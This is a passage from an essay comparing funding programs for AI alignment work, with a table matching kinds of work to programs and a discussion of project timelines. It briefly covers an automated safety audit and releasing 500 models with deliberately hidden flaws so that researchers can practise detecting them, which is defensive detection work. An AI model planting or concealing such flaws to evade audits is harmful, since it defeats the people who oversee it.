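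In an intermediate case, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the agent was trying to raise the model's score on that same kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. The result shows that automation can help with known problems in a powerful model, but it doesn't show that automation can find problems that nobody has listed.

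### Which program suits which work

Founder programs are therefore much more doubtful for some kinds of alignment work than for others. The matches below are judgments, because no program has compared them.

| Work | Best available feedback | Program that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Security products | Sales | A start-up program such as Entrepreneurs First |
| Evaluation services | Whether the tests find failures that others can confirm | Co-founder matching, with independent funding |
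| Tools and datasets | Whether unaffiliated researchers keep using them | A focused research organization |
| Several methods for one measurable goal | Comparison on the same hidden test | A coordinated research program |
| Fixes for well-known failures | Benchmarks the team hasn't seen | Small grants, prizes or automated researchers |
| New theory | Slow expert judgment | Long-term support for an individual |

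Tools and datasets are the easiest nonprofit work to judge. If a team releases 500 models with known hidden flaws so that others can practice finding them, it can count how many laboratories use the models and track which methods improve. Researchers may still practice on the wrong flaws, so the team should keep adding new ones. This work needs engineers and experienced managers as much as original ideas, which suits Convergent's approach to hiring.

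Evaluation services can earn revenue, but their customers are usually the developers whose models they test. An evaluator that keeps finding serious problems may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. A donor or government could pay for the tests instead, and occasionally give the evaluator a model with a flaw the funder already knows about. If the evaluator misses most of these known flaws, the funder should be willing to stop paying, even if the developers are happy with the evaluator's work.

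Founder programs are worst suited to new theory. A mathematician trying to work out what it would mean for an AI to share human goals may have nothing to show for two years, which is far too long for a program that expects a pitch after three months. She also may not need an organization. A funder could pay her salary for several years, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does for its scientists, and help her hire people only if the work needs them. The funder would still have to choose her mostly on the judgment of other researchers, so it should expect many of these projects to fail.

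### Projects that may finish too late

A focused research organization typically takes three to seven years. Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do most alignment research differ widely, and the right kind of program depends a lot on which forecast is correct.

Suppose a founder spends 2027 finding staff and money, then runs a project from 2028 through 2032. If AI systems can do most alignment research by 2029, only her early results will arrive in time to influence how people use those systems. If AI systems can't do this until 2047, other researchers will have 14 years to use what she built. Kidd's plan to multiply the size of the field over eight years would also be unfinished in 2029, because it would end in about 2033.

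A funder can choose sensibly between long and short projects without knowing when AI systems will take over. Suppose a five-year project would be worth 10 units if they take over late and 1 unit if they take over early, while an 18-month project would be worth 4 units either way. The longer project is the better choice unless the early date is more than two-thirds likely. Different values would change the answer, but a funder who thinks short forecasts are merely plausible shouldn't abandon every long project.

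She can also ask for results along the way. The team with the 500 flawed models could release 20 after six months and add more over time. Automated researchers would need good tests as much as human researchers do, so this work should be useful under either forecast. A project to build an AI research assistant would be much riskier, for the same reason that ARIA canceled its £18 million call.

Short forecasts also weaken the case for backing unknown founders, because a program can't learn from what its founders achieve over five years if the most important decisions come in three. In that case, money should go mostly to experienced leaders and to teams that already work well together. If the long forecasts are right, programs have time to try less proven people and learn from the results.
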